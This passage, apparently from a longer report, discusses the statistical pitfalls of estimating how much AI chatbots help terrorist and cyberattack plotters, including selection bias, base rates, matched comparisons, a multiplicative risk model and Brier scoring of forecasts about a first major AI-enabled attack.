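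| Users of unmonitored models go unseen | Too low for AI's total effect, but unclear for the average user |
| Few people write up cases where AI made no difference | Too high, because the failures and the redundant help are missing |

To see how the first error works, suppose that 30% of plots with AI succeed, compared with 20% of plots without it. Researchers learn the details of 90% of the failures but only 40% of the successes, perhaps because successful attackers often die and destroy their phones. Of every 100 plots with AI, their collection contains 63 failures and 12 successes, a success rate of 16%. Anyone who compared that with the true 20% rate for plots without AI would wrongly conclude that chatbots make terrorists less effective. There is a smaller error in the other direction, because clumsy plotters may rely more on chatbots and get caught more often.

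Selective publication can have an even larger effect. If AI was necessary in 10 of 100 incidents, and investigators write up 80% of those but only 10% of the other 90, they publish eight cases in which AI was necessary and nine in which it wasn't. AI was then necessary in 47% of published incidents but only 10% of all incidents. Companies may also leave out cases that make their safeguards look bad, which would partly offset this error.

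The visible cases could overstate the average uplift if people who run a model on their own computer are skilled attackers who need little help, or understate it if those people are getting help that a monitored chatbot would have refused.

*Guardrails Under Test* calls arrests and prosecutions a "lagging indicator" because they reflect what people did months or years earlier. A collection of court cases from 2026 therefore partly measures the effect of the weaker models of 2024 and 2025, and probably understates what current models add.

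Interviews can reveal uses of AI that never lead to an arrest. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) describes Boko Haram as having integrated AI into combat and daily operations, and such routine use would seldom reach a court. But the interviews cannot include fighters who followed bad advice from AI and died.

### Why AI use among offenders would rise anyway

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than any earlier consumer application. The German broadcaster DW later cited their analysis as evidence that would-be attackers are turning to AI for planning as well as propaganda. Neither ChatGPT's rapid growth nor attackers' use of AI shows that AI helped any of them.

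An analyst should expect more plots to involve AI as chatbot use spreads, whether or not AI helps the plotters. Suppose a country has 40 violent plots a year, and its plotters use chatbots about as often as other people their age. If the share who use them grows from 5% to 50%, the number of plots involving a chatbot grows from two to 20, even with zero uplift. The recorded number may grow even faster as police learn to check suspects' chat histories.

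A better sign of uplift would be a rise in the total number of plots, in the share that succeed, or in the harm they do. Each can also rise for other reasons, such as a war abroad or a cut in police budgets. If plotters used chatbots much more than similar people who weren't planning violence, that would suggest they found AI useful for their plans, but not that they needed it.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If so, nearly every plot will eventually involve AI in some form. An analyst will then learn almost nothing from the mere presence of AI, and plots without it will be too rare to serve as a comparison.

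### Similar plots with and without AI

Researchers could match plots that used AI with similar plots that didn't, while plots without AI still occur. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) compares how four categories of threat actor exploit AI tools. This helps show who uses AI for what, but to estimate uplift, researchers would also need to compare AI users with people in the same category who didn't use AI.

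The invented figures below illustrate why the plotters have to be alike.

| Plotters | Successes with AI | Successes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 14 of 20 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Unskilled | 16 of 80 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| All | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

AI helps both skilled and unskilled plotters, but overall it seems to make no difference because unskilled plotters use it more and succeed less often. If the plotters within each group are otherwise alike, AI was necessary for at least 29% of the skilled plotters' successes with it and at least half of the unskilled plotters'.

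Researchers would also have to match on intent, using signs such as how long someone had been planning or whether they had spent money on the plot. They should measure both skill and intent from before the person first asked a chatbot for help. Otherwise, a novice who learned everything from the chatbot would count as skilled, and the matching would hide the uplift. The plots should also come from the same few years, because a plot from 2015 faced different policing.

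It can be hard to establish that a plot involved no AI, especially if nobody searched the plotter's devices. If plotters who secretly used a chatbot are counted as non-users, any real effect will tend to look smaller. Chance is also hard to rule out when there are few cases. If six of twelve plots with AI succeeded and three of twelve without it, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. Researchers could learn more from each case by comparing how many days plotters spent stuck on an obstacle, instead of only whether they succeeded.

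### From cases to risk models

Quantitative risk models try to estimate the harm from all attacks of a given type, including those nobody has examined. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this for nine types of cyberattack by combining four factors, which in the simplest case multiply together:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

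The report distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Volume uplift means people can launch more attacks, efficacy uplift means an attack is more likely to succeed, and target uplift means people are better able to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. Findings from individual cases can inform estimates of each kind, as in this invented example.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Relevant case finding |
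|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | Who could not have attacked at all without AI |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 5 | 6 | How much time AI saved per attack |
| Probability of success | 10% | 12% | How often AI got someone past an obstacle |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | Whether AI brought richer victims within reach |
| Expected annual damage | $10 million | $19 million | |

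The damage nearly doubles even though no factor rises by more than a fifth. An analyst who examined the incidents one by one might correctly find that AI was rarely necessary and still underestimate its overall effect.

Errors multiply in the same way. If selective publication leads analysts to overstate each of the four factors by 20%, their total will be about twice the true figure.

The risk model currently uses historical cases mainly to set its baseline without AI, along with threat intelligence and expert review. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers asked nine experts to judge how an AI model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks would translate into each factor for one type of attack. Language models playing the part of experts provided estimates at a larger scale. Estimated total risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, and there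 was no consistent pattern in whether AI helped stronger or weaker attackers more.

The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the probabilities of success. Good case records could therefore help most with the first three. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

A model built from past cases can also miss kinds of attack that haven't happened yet. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose that analysts also imagine possible catastrophes systematically and combine those scenarios with quantitative estimates.

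### Predictions about a first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, tries to look ahead in this way. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

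The computer scientist Stephen Casper, one of its authors, told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that a major event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting falls below that threshold and was not a cyber, biological or chemical attack.

Casper expects the AI involved to be either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly safeguarded closed model from a leading company. This forecast is rather safe because it excludes little except well-safeguarded closed models. It could hardly fail if, after an attack, people took the chatbot's help as proof that its safeguards were poor. Scorers should therefore decide in advance what counts as poorly safeguarded, for instance by using test results published before the attack.

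They should also decide what "AI-enabled" requires. If it requires only that the attackers used AI, the first such event may be an attack that would have killed just as many people without AI. If it requires that AI was necessary for the harm to pass the threshold, scorers may have to wait years for the evidence and may pick a different event as the first. A fair scorer could report the result under both definitions.

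A case analysis usually ends in a probability, and scorers can use that probability to evaluate forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance that attackers would use an open-weight model would score 0.04 if they did and 0.64 if they didn't. If investigators think there is a 70% chance that they did, the expected score is 0.70 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.64, or 0.22.

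One attack would be a very small test of the forecasters' judgement, even with nine predictions to score, because several could turn out right or wrong together. The test might also be uneven, because a company can search its logs for an attacker who used its closed model, but investigators may never find out that an attacker used an open model if the attacker destroyed the computer it ran on.
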